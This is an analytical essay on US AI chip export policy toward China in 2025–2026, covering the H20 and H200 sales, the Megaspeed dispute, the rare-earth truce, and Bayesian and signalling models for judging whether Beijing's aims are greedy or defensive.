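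In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, and in January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. By May 2026 it had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, said that deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). In late August *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji, cited unnamed sources who said that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips. It also reported that the United States would let each Chinese company buy up to 100,000.

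### Less than 1% of revenue

Nvidia's quarterly report of 26 August confirms that the trade was small (Nvidia, 2026). The company said it had licences to ship small amounts of H200s to particular Chinese customers, but that the Chinese government had restricted the sales. It had made only a fraction of the shipments the licences allowed. They brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 July, or less than $890 million.

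H20 sales in the quarter of the April 2025 ban had been five times that, and nearly 12% of data-centre revenue. So Nvidia was selling China much less under the policy that critics call a gift than it had before the ban. Whether the sales count as a concession depends on the baseline, because they gave China more than a complete ban would have but never returned to their level of early 2025.

The United States also requires every H200 to pass an inspection on American soil before it goes to China, and Nvidia pays a 25% tariff when it brings the chip into the United States. Nvidia said it couldn't pass any of the tariff on to its customers, so the tariff hurt its profits but doesn't explain why Chinese companies bought so little. Nvidia says they bought little because Beijing restricted the purchases.

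These figures warrant some caution. *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Nvidia withdrew its earlier conclusions about its internal financial controls, including those in the August filing. The company is also checking whether certain shipments in Taiwan complied with American rules. The withdrawal concerns the controls, not the 1% figure itself, and Nvidia's forecasts are consistent with that figure. Its November outlook again assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

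### Dependence or denial

Lutnick argues that sales give America leverage over China. A Chinese laboratory that trains its models on Nvidia's chips also writes its code for Nvidia's software and trains its engineers on American tools, so switching to Huawei would be slow and expensive. Its money goes to an American company rather than a Chinese competitor. If relations worsen, Washington can threaten to cut off the supply.

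Jensen Huang made the commercial version of this argument in May 2025, when he called export controls "a failure" and said they had reduced Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from almost 95% to 50%. In April 2026 he again argued against refusing to sell, saying that "conceding the entire market" would not help the United States win in the long run.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the other camp in the administration, which wants to deny China advanced American technology and keep as much of the advantage as possible at home. Croucher points out that this camp only has to show that controls will delay China and make catching up more expensive, not that they will stop Chinese innovation forever.

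The evidence so far is mostly against the dependence argument. A threat to cut off supply works only if the customer buys a lot and has no other supplier, and Beijing made sure that its companies didn't buy a lot. Lutnick made this more likely by announcing the plan to make them dependent. The H20 ban must also have discouraged purchases. A Chinese company that planned its data centre around the H20 in March 2025 lost its supplier in April and formally got it back in July. Its managers had reason to think the supply unreliable even without a regulator's warning.

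The argument also assumes that each sale by Nvidia is a sale lost to Huawei. But China doesn't make enough good chips to meet its own demand, so Huawei can probably sell whatever it makes, and Nvidia's sales mostly fill the remaining gap. Nvidia's sales would begin to hurt Huawei once Huawei's production caught up with demand, and Beijing would then have the most reason to shut Nvidia out.

### Megaspeed

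The dispute between the two camps became public in November 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia processors. Its accusers say it sent some of them to blacklisted Chinese buyers, which Megaspeed strongly denies. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation into the company, and Nvidia's board is conducting an independent inquiry into possible breaches of the export rules.

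Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the State Department, the Defense Department and the US Trade Representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on an export blacklist for months. But he said "Commerce has the pen", meaning that Lutnick's department decides. Axios reported that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room. The Commerce Department denies that this happened.

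If the accusations are true, they count against both policies. Bessent's camp would have failed to deny China the chips, and Lutnick's would have gained no leverage over the buyers, because Washington can't threaten to cut off a supply it doesn't control. Huang and Lutnick could answer that leaks are inevitable, so Nvidia may as well sell openly and take the whole market, while Bessent's camp could reply that Commerce never tried hard enough to stop the leaks.

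*Why the Nvidia scandal is a national security issue* (Bond and Lucas, 2026) describes an administration under intense scrutiny over how it let the best American chips reach China. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) goes further and accuses Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" for China to exploit. If that is right, whether it was appeasement depends on the motive. Officials who left a loophole open because they feared Beijing's reaction would be appeasing China in Treisman's sense. If they did it to protect Nvidia's sales, they would be putting business before security, which may be just as harmful but calls for a different remedy.

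### Rare earths and the trade truce

The chip sales were part of a larger trade dispute. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. At talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up those licences and the United States agreed to lift some of its own restrictions. When the H20 sales resumed in July, Lutnick and Bessent said they were part of the rare earths deal.

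Chinese officials did ask for more. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that they wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of. At the same time, Chinese regulators were telling companies not to buy finished American chips. Relaxing the memory controls would have strengthened China more lastingly than selling it H20s because the memory, like chipmaking machines, would help China make its own chips.

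A bigger clash came that autumn. On 29 September the Commerce Department issued its rule on firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies. Ten days later Beijing announced far wider controls on rare earths, some of which applied to goods made outside China, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of October he met Xi in South Korea, and the two governments called a truce. Washington suspended the ownership rule and Beijing suspended the October controls, each for a year, so the American retreat over the rule was not entirely unilateral.

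This sequence is the critics' best evidence for premise 2. Beijing restricted rare earths in April and got the H20 back in July. It made a similar but much larger threat in October, and Washington gave way again. In return, China mostly offered relief from shortages it had caused or threatened to cause, which is closer to a ransom than to an exchange of favours. Beijing also kept the licensing system it had introduced in April, so it can cut supplies again.

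But the same events also fit a spiral of retaliation. Washington moved first both times, with tariffs in April and the ownership rule in September. Each time, Beijing retaliated, and then both sides eased off together. Starting the account in April rather than July makes the events look like mutual retaliation instead of a concession followed by a bigger threat.

The H200 decision looks more like a unilateral concession than the H20 reversal does, because it came several weeks after the truce and its published conditions required nothing of the Chinese government. It is also the decision that Beijing seemed least eager to accept.

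### What each side expected

The table sets the main expectations beside what happened between July 2025 and November 2026.

| Reading | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions invite demands | Beijing takes the chips and asks for more | It took few chips, but asked for memory and threatened to cut off rare earths again |
| Reassurance calms a fearful rival | Beijing reciprocates and slows its own build-up | It relaxed rare-earth controls as part of bargains, but kept building its own chips |
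| Sales create dependence | Chinese companies buy heavily and put off switching | Regulators limited purchases and promoted Chinese chips |
| Sales transfer power | China gets much closer to the American level of compute | Too few licensed chips arrived to make much difference |

Beijing mostly declined the offer and went on building its own chips. This fits poorly with the view that a greedy state takes whatever a weak opponent offers, and with the hope that relaxing the controls would persuade Beijing to ease its drive for self-sufficiency.

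A refusal is also weak evidence of motive. A government might avoid relying on its rival's chips because it feared being cut off, or because it planned to attack Taiwan and expected sanctions.

### Access and self-sufficiency together

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks China is both buying American chips and building its own, although supporters of the sales often present these as alternatives. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, compares this strategy to an investor's portfolio. Chinese companies use American chips to stay near the frontier now, while the state spends tens of billions of dollars on replacing them later, and relaxing the controls makes both easier.

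Beijing's instructions to Chinese companies fit this account. It told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their tools at home. According to reports that Bresnick cites, officials wanted AI laboratories to run finished models on Chinese chips but considered allowing H200s for advanced research. Rules like these let American chips fill the gaps in Chinese supply without taking over the market.

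Bresnick also rejects the claim that strict controls would drive China towards self-sufficiency. China's leaders identified chips as a weakness more than a decade ago, and they know that Washington could cut them off at any time. A pause in the controls doesn't change that, so they will keep subsidising Chinese chipmakers. If he is right, Washington gives up some of its advantage by selling chips and doesn't slow China's push for self-sufficiency.

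Bresnick worries most about the Chinese armed forces. A Georgetown study of thousands of their procurement documents found requests for AI to fly drones, pick out targets and advise commanders. DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the documents, and DeepSeek trains on American hardware. Excluding military buyers from the H200 licences therefore doesn't stop the military from benefiting, because it can adopt a model that a civilian company has trained. But Bresnick accepts that some military uses, such as recognising objects in images, don't need advanced chips. He recommends controls to gain time and doesn't expect them to stop China's military progress.

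His account, written in June 2026 before the first deliveries, is persuasive about what Beijing wants but fits less well with what happened next. Beijing held purchases well below what Washington allowed. If American chips served both halves of the strategy as well as he suggests, Beijing could have let its companies use all their licences and still kept its quotas. It may have given self-sufficiency more weight than the word "portfolio" suggests, or its companies may already have had enough access by other routes.

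### Why the episode is a poor test

Neither Trump nor Lutnick presented the sales as reassurance. To test whether reassurance works, Washington would have had to tell Beijing that it didn't want to hold China down, and choose a gesture that made this believable. Lutnick instead described a plan to get Chinese developers "addicted", which sounds like preparation for blackmail to a frightened government. Beijing's refusal therefore doesn't show how it would respond to a pledge not to attack its data centres, or to a limit that bound both countries.

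The H200 sales are also a weak test of premise 2. Supporters defended them as good for business, so they gave Beijing little evidence about American resolve. The retreats over rare earths are a better test, but they covered tariffs, software and magnets as well as chips. Nobody outside the talks can say how much allowing H20 sales contributed to China's decision to speed up its rare-earth licences.

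The controls imposed before 2025 also make it harder to judge whether chip sales keep China dependent on American technology. Huang can argue that Washington tried his policy only after it had driven Chinese customers to Huawei. Supporters of controls can answer that Beijing's campaign for its own chips began long before 2022. Both may be right, because a government can pursue self-sufficiency for years and still progress much faster once its companies have no choice. A few months of small, heavily restricted sales can't show what would have happened without the controls.

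It is also unclear how much the United States was withholding. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the 20,000 H200s that reportedly reached ByteDance and Tencent would add only about 3% to Feith's central estimate of what had already been smuggled in. ByteDance and Alibaba also train models on advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Beijing could refuse H200s more easily if its best companies were using better chips abroad.

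Nvidia's accounts can't fill this gap. The company assigns revenue to regions by where its direct customers have their headquarters, and it warns that the chips may end up elsewhere. In one quarter of 2025 it billed $10.1 billion to Singapore for products "almost always shipped elsewhere". Most of this seems to have been innocent, since American companies accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed there. But counting only licensed shipments to China would miss smuggled and rented compute. If the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres cuts off much of that supply, Beijing may find the H200 harder to refuse.

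## What evidence would tell the two readings apart?

Washington learned little about China's aims when Beijing turned down most of the H200s, because a frightened government and a greedy one would both want to make their own chips. Much of what China does is just as ambiguous. Either kind of government would steal American technology if it could, hide its military research and distrust American assurances. The same events can therefore make both critics of accommodation and advocates of restraint more confident.

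Beijing has the same problem interpreting American actions. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on data centres abroad. China's foreign ministry complained that the rule ran counter to understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The United States might have written such a rule whether it wanted only to protect itself or to dominate China.

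### How much an observation should change a belief

Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

new odds of greed = old odds × P(act if China is greedy) / P(act if China seeks security)

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that China is greedy and that it seeks only security. If Chinese companies would distil American models with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, learning of the distillation should raise this person's belief in greed from 0.5 to only 0.57. (All the probabilities here are illustrative, not estimates.) Suppose instead that both countries accept a limit on training, the United States keeps to it, and inspectors find China training a forbidden model in secret. If the probability of that is 0.6 for a greedy China and 0.1 for a security-seeking one, belief in greed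 should rise from 0.5 to 0.86.

Restraint is also evidence. In the distillation example, a greedy China would refrain from distillation with probability 0.2 and a security-seeking one with probability 0.4. If Chinese companies gave up distillation while they could still get away with it, the probability that China is greedy should fall to 0.33, a bigger change than the distillation caused.

Weak evidence can add up if the pieces are independent: five independent acts, each as ambiguous as the distillation, would raise the probability of greed to 0.81. But distillation, smuggling and the drive to make chips at home may all follow from a single decision to catch up with the United States. If they do, a long list of Chinese misdeeds can be weaker evidence of greed than it looks, because each new example adds almost nothing about the motive to someone who already knows about the decision.

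Repetition does help when the evidence is delay in negotiations. *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong 2023) describes talks between Japan and Russia over Manchuria in 1903. Russian diplomats blamed their slow replies on bureaucracy, illness in the royal family and the emperor's holidays. Japan tolerated this for months, then concluded that Russia was using the time to build up its forces, and went to war in 1904. In Dong's model, one delay reveals little because honest governments are slow too, but accidents seldom keep recurring. Suppose a stalling government delays nine rounds in ten and an honest one delays half of them. If the two are equally likely at first, one delay raises the probability that the government is stalling to 0.64, and three in a row raise it to 0.85. Even then, the other side has learned only that the government is stalling, which a frightened state might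 also do while it armed.

### Six things to watch

The table lists observations that people on either side might cite, with what each reading predicts.

| Observation | If China is greedy | If China seeks security | How diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands after it accepts a concession | They grow and spread to new subjects | They stop, or stay close to the original fear | High if they spread to matters unrelated to its safety, otherwise low |
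| Response to a small, reversible step | It often reciprocates, to win trust | It often reciprocates, unless it suspects a trick | Low, but higher if reciprocating puts more at risk |
| Intrusive verification | It refuses, or hides work elsewhere | It may accept, though it fears spying | High if it accepts, low if it refuses |
| Conduct in a field where it leads | It uses the lead to make gains | It uses the lead to protect itself or retaliate | Medium, because retaliation and coercion look alike |
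| Use of conceded compute | Military as well as civilian | Military as well as civilian | Low, unless the particular military use is known |
| Effort when the American threat recedes | It continues or speeds up | It slackens, perhaps after some years | High if it slackens, low if it continues |

In several of these tests, one result would be more informative than the other. If a greedy China would accept intrusive inspections with probability 0.1 and a security-seeking one with probability 0.4, acceptance would lower the probability that China is greedy from 0.5 to 0.2. Refusal would raise it only to 0.6, because even a peaceful China would probably refuse. A greedy state that was behind might welcome inspections if they came with a limit that stopped the leader first, so acceptance is more informative when the limit also holds China back.

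Checking whether China's demands grow after it wins concessions would come closest to a direct test of premise 2, but nobody has done this properly. Beijing's 2025 request for memory chips is ambiguous, because memory also helps a country that fears being cut off. If China won a concession on AI and soon afterward demanded that Washington accept a new territorial claim, that would be much harder to explain by fear.

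China's conduct over rare earths may hint at how it would use a lead in AI, but so far it has mostly retaliated. If China kept up the pressure after Washington withdrew the measure that provoked it, that would be better evidence of greed. More evidence may come soon. China has promised to take "necessary steps" in response to the November rule, yet Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the trade truce that expires in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

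Military use of American chips alarms critics most and is a good reason to refuse sales, but like military-civil fusion, it reveals little about China's aims. Washington would learn more from knowing whether China was using the chips to plan a landing on Taiwan or to hide its submarines, though intelligence agencies may not be able to tell.

It would be a very good test to reduce the American threat and see whether China relaxes, if anyone could arrange it. The threat would have to recede visibly and stay low for years. Chinese officials know that the next president could reverse whatever this one does, so even a security-seeking China might keep up its effort for a long time.

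### What makes a signal costly

China could also try to prove that its aims are limited, so Washington doesn't have to wait for events. A statement wouldn't be enough, because any government can make one. China would need to send a costly signal, which is an act whose costs would deter a state with different aims from copying it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts such signals by whether the state bears the cost now or later, and by whether the amount depends on what it does afterwards.

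| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does its later conduct matter? | How China might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | It abandons a half-built military data centre |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | It commits itself to funding an inspection agency for ten years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | It makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
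| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | It deposits money abroad and forfeits it if it cheats |

Quek tested all four types of costly signal on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over some territory. He varied the cost of the threat on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. Sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands made the threat more believable at a cost of 10 but not at 2. Reducible costs made it more believable at both levels.

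Proving restraint is harder than proving resolve. Patell and Guest consider a United States that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to dissuade China from a preventive war. Suppose the United States would lose 4 units of value in the war. A restrained government would give up as much as 4 to avoid it. A government that secretly meant to dominate China, and valued domination at 6, would give up as much as 10, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to dominate. The aggressive government will therefore bear any sunk cost that the restrained one would, so bearing it doesn't show China which kind of government it faces. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

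A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If dominating China would bring a penalty of 7, neither kind of American government would do it. China still wouldn't know which kind it faced, but that would matter less. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.

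Rented compute could also give Beijing something to lose by breaking a promise on AI. Washington could license the rentals in return for the promise, and the operators could cut off access after a violation. But Beijing might not want to give Washington that leverage.

### When power or aims change

A signal sent now may not bind a state after AI has made it much stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A penalty of 7 deters a government that values domination at 6, but not if AI raises that value to 60. The penalty may also shrink. Trade sanctions matter less to a country whose economy has grown enormously, and other countries may be unable to impose them on a state with a decisive advantage.

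The problem affects Chinese signals at least as much as American ones. China is now behind in AI, so it might sincerely accept equal limits today because they would hold the United States back, and reject them once it had taken the lead. Breaking a promise about Taiwan would hurt China as long as sanctions could cut it off from foreign chips. That penalty weakens as China makes more chips at home, so a promise that is credible in 2026 may be much less credible in 2031.

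Patell and Guest's other difficulty, the type-shift problem, is that a state's aims may change. New leaders take over, and existing leaders may want more once they can get it. Suppose China would lose 2 by starting a preventive war and 10 if the United States came to dominate it. China should hold back only if it thinks there is at most a 2/10 chance that a restrained United States will later turn aggressive. A Chinese official who compares the last few American presidents might well think the chance is higher.

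Americans have similar reasons to doubt China. Xi was born in 1953, and whoever succeeds him may want something different. Foreigners know when an American election might change policy, but China could change course with little warning. Chinese aims might also grow without a change of leader, as Doshi thinks they did whenever American power seemed to decline.

Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can help when a government's aims change, because each meeting provides fresh evidence. The new AI safety channel is for handling incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and opening it would require little sacrifice from either government. A government that used it to report an accident in one of its own laboratories would give up more, and the report would be better evidence of good faith.

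### Small steps as tests

In a 1962 book, the American psychologist Charles Osgood set out graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT), a way for hostile states to send each other a series of signals. A government announces a new, peaceful policy and takes a conciliatory step without waiting for an agreement. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), the step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed.

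The government then invites its rival to respond but doesn't specify how, because a tense rival would probably think any specific demand excessive. If the rival reciprocates, the government takes a larger step. If not, it takes a few more small ones. If the rival does something aggressive, the government gives a measured response to show that the policy isn't a sign of weakness. The opening step would be appeasement by Treisman's definition, but Osgood meant it to be small enough that a state could tolerate getting nothing in return.

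Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, credits this method with the partial nuclear test ban. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union paused its tests too, and the two countries completed a treaty within two months. In 1991 President George H.W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Moscow made similarly large cuts. Both cases are encouraging, but the first came just after the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments, and the second came as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

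An earlier pause in nuclear testing ended worse, and it shows that past compliance does not guarantee that a state will keep complying. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, recounts that a moratorium agreed in 1958 held for nearly three years before Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd asked when such steps reveal anything about a state's aims. He found that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. The size of the step is crucial, as a two-round version of his model shows. A security-seeking state gets 3 if both sides cooperate, 2 if it exploits the other, 1 if both compete and 0 if the other exploits it. A greedy state's payoffs are the same, except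 that it gets 3 for exploiting the other and 2 for mutual cooperation.

Suppose each state sees a 20% chance that the other seeks only security, and the first round matters half as much as the second. Suppose also that a state can win a security-seeking partner's trust only by cooperating in the first round. If security-seeking states cooperate at once and greedy ones don't, the choices are worth:

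| State | Cooperates in the first round | Competes in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | 0.5 × (0.2 × 3) + (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.7 | 0.5 × (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) + 1 = 1.6 |
| Greedy | 0.5 × (0.2 × 2) + (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.6 | 0.5 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) + 1 = 1.7 |

Greedy and security-seeking states each do best by revealing themselves only when the first round matters between 40% and 67% as much as the second. If it matters only a fifth as much, a greedy state does better by pretending to be security-seeking (a payoff of 1.48 against 1.28), so its cooperation doesn't show which kind it is. If both rounds matter equally, a security-seeking state won't risk cooperating (2.0 against 2.2). If each state sees just a 10% chance that the other is peaceful, the range drops and narrows to between 20% and 25%. Even very suspicious states can therefore find a first step that works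 in theory, but it has to be smaller and they have less room for error.

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) had 321 people, nearly all students, play this game for money. Greedy players often pretended to be security-seeking when the stakes were low. At the lowest stakes, security-seeking players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, compared with nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of security-seeking players cooperated most in the second round after a first round with middling stakes, as Kydd predicted. But when trust was low, 60–80% of these pairs still ended in conflict, even at middling stakes. If governments behave at all like this, China failing a test would be only modest evidence that it is greedy.

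The Shenzhen agreement on military AI would be a poor first test. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work, so a greedy state could sign it and lose nothing. A Chinese crackdown on distillation would be more informative, because it would slow Chinese laboratories down and American companies could check whether suspicious traffic had fallen. Washington could respond by licensing some rented compute, which it could withdraw if the traffic returned.

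### A patient greedy state

Critics can object that a patient greedy state would pass every small test and cheat only on one that mattered. Sarah Bidgood, who recommends GRIT for US-Russian relations, acknowledges a version of this objection by the scholar Nicholas Wheeler. Wheeler points out that the method doesn't ensure that a state trustworthy on small matters will stay trustworthy as the stakes and the temptation grow. Osgood himself later put more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first.

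The objection is especially serious for AI. If the last round decides who controls superintelligence, almost any step available today matters far less than 40% as much as that round. By Kydd's logic, a greedy China would then cooperate until that round, and so would a greedy United States.

Washington can reduce the reward for pretending. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, argues that a declining state should keep up limited containment while it tests a rising one. A greedy rival then gains less by faking cooperation, so a rival's cooperation is better evidence of its intentions. In the example above, suppose the first round matters a fifth as much as the second, and continued chip controls cut the prize for fooling a trusting partner from 3 to 1.5. Pretending is then worth 1.18 to a greedy state, less than the 1.28 it still gets from competing at once, so it stops pretending. A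 security-seeking state still prefers to cooperate, as long as the controls don't spoil the benefits of honest cooperation. Yoder accepts that hedging causes some competition between states whose goals are compatible. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, go further, arguing that even limited conflict can help possible adversaries build trust.

Washington could also test China's aims by removing constraints on it in one region. In *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (2019), Yoder argues that a declining state can learn about a rising one this way. A hostile state is likely to seize the opportunity, so restraint is some evidence that the rising state isn't hostile. His dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, applies this argument to the American withdrawal from Eastern Europe after the Second World War, which preceded the Cold War, and to Britain's withdrawal from the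 Western Hemisphere, which preceded its friendship with the United States.

A test of China's intentions on AI would have to offer it a chance to cheat that the United States could observe and survive, which clearly rules out Taiwan. Washington might instead rent Chinese laboratories a large amount of compute for civilian research, in a data centre outside China, and watch for attempts to evade the monitoring. This would catch a government that cheated early, but no test of present conduct can rule out one that is willing to behave well for ten years first. Still, a greedy China that waited that long would have given up ten years of gains, and the United States could use the time to make its networks and allies harder to attack.

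### What would change each side's mind

Suppose a critic dismisses every friendly Chinese act as a trick because a greedy China would be exactly as likely as a peaceful one to do it. If each would accept inspections 30% of the time, each would refuse 70% of the time, so a refusal wouldn't be evidence of greed either. The same applies to an advocate of restraint who attributes every hostile act to fear. If fear would produce those acts just as often as greed would, their absence can't show that China is peaceful.

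Critics should become less confident that China is greedy if it accepted inspectors at its largest training sites under a limit that constrained it too, or if it took a concession on AI and asked for nothing further over the next few years. A real slowdown in its military build-up after American reassurance should reduce their confidence even more. Advocates of restraint should change their minds if inspectors found a secret training programme while the United States was keeping its side of a bargain, or if China kept up its coercion after the American measure that prompted it had ended. They should also change their minds if China began using coercion over matters it had never called vital, against countries that posed no threat to it.

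Both sides should write down their predictions beforehand, with probabilities, because it is easy to believe after an event that one expected it all along. Disagreements about the probabilities would also show whether the two sides differ about China's aims or about how a frightened government behaves.

### Deciding without good evidence

Waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. In the earlier calculation, the defender lost 4 by fighting. Conceding lost it 1 if the rival's aims were limited and 6 if they were unlimited, as a greedy China's would be. At even odds, the expected loss from conceding is 3.5, so the defender concedes. Evidence as weak as the distillation would leave that loss below 4 whichever way it turned out, so the defender would concede anyway and gain nothing by waiting. Evidence as strong as finding a secret training programme, or finding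 none under good inspection, would reduce the expected loss from 3.5 to about 3.05. Waiting for it is worthwhile if the delay adds a loss of less than 0.45.

Good evidence may well not arrive in time, particularly if AI advances as fast as Anthropic expects. Washington would then have to compare what it would lose by trusting a greedy China with what it would lose by provoking a frightened one. Misplaced trust is likely to do more damage when the issue is chipmaking machines and know-how, and provocation when the issue is a mutual promise not to attack data centres. For a limit on training, which mistake is worse depends mostly on how soon inspectors would notice cheating.

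Washington can also make its decisions easier to correct by giving a concession an expiry date and saying in advance which Chinese actions would lead to its renewal. Export controls need stated conditions for relaxing them too, because Beijing has little reason to prove that its aims are limited if nothing it does would get the controls relaxed.
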